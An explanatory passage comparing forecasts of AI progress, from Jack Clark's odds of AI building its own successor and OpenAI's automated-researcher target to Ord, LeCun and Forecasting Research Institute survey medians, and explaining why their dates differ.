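People who expect rapid progress mostly extend these trends. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Both companies can see unpublished results, but they have a commercial interest in seeming close to such systems.

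Others expect the trends to slow or doubt that they will lead to human-level intelligence. Ord, in a 2026 discussion of his work on AI and compute, expected appreciable slowing from 2027. Yann LeCun, who favours systems that learn a model of the world, doesn't consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives median arrival dates for general AI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

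These dates refer to different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Clark's is for a system that can do AI research without help, while the institute's is for one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could meet Clark's condition years before the institute's, although the remaining gap might close quickly if AI then did its own research.
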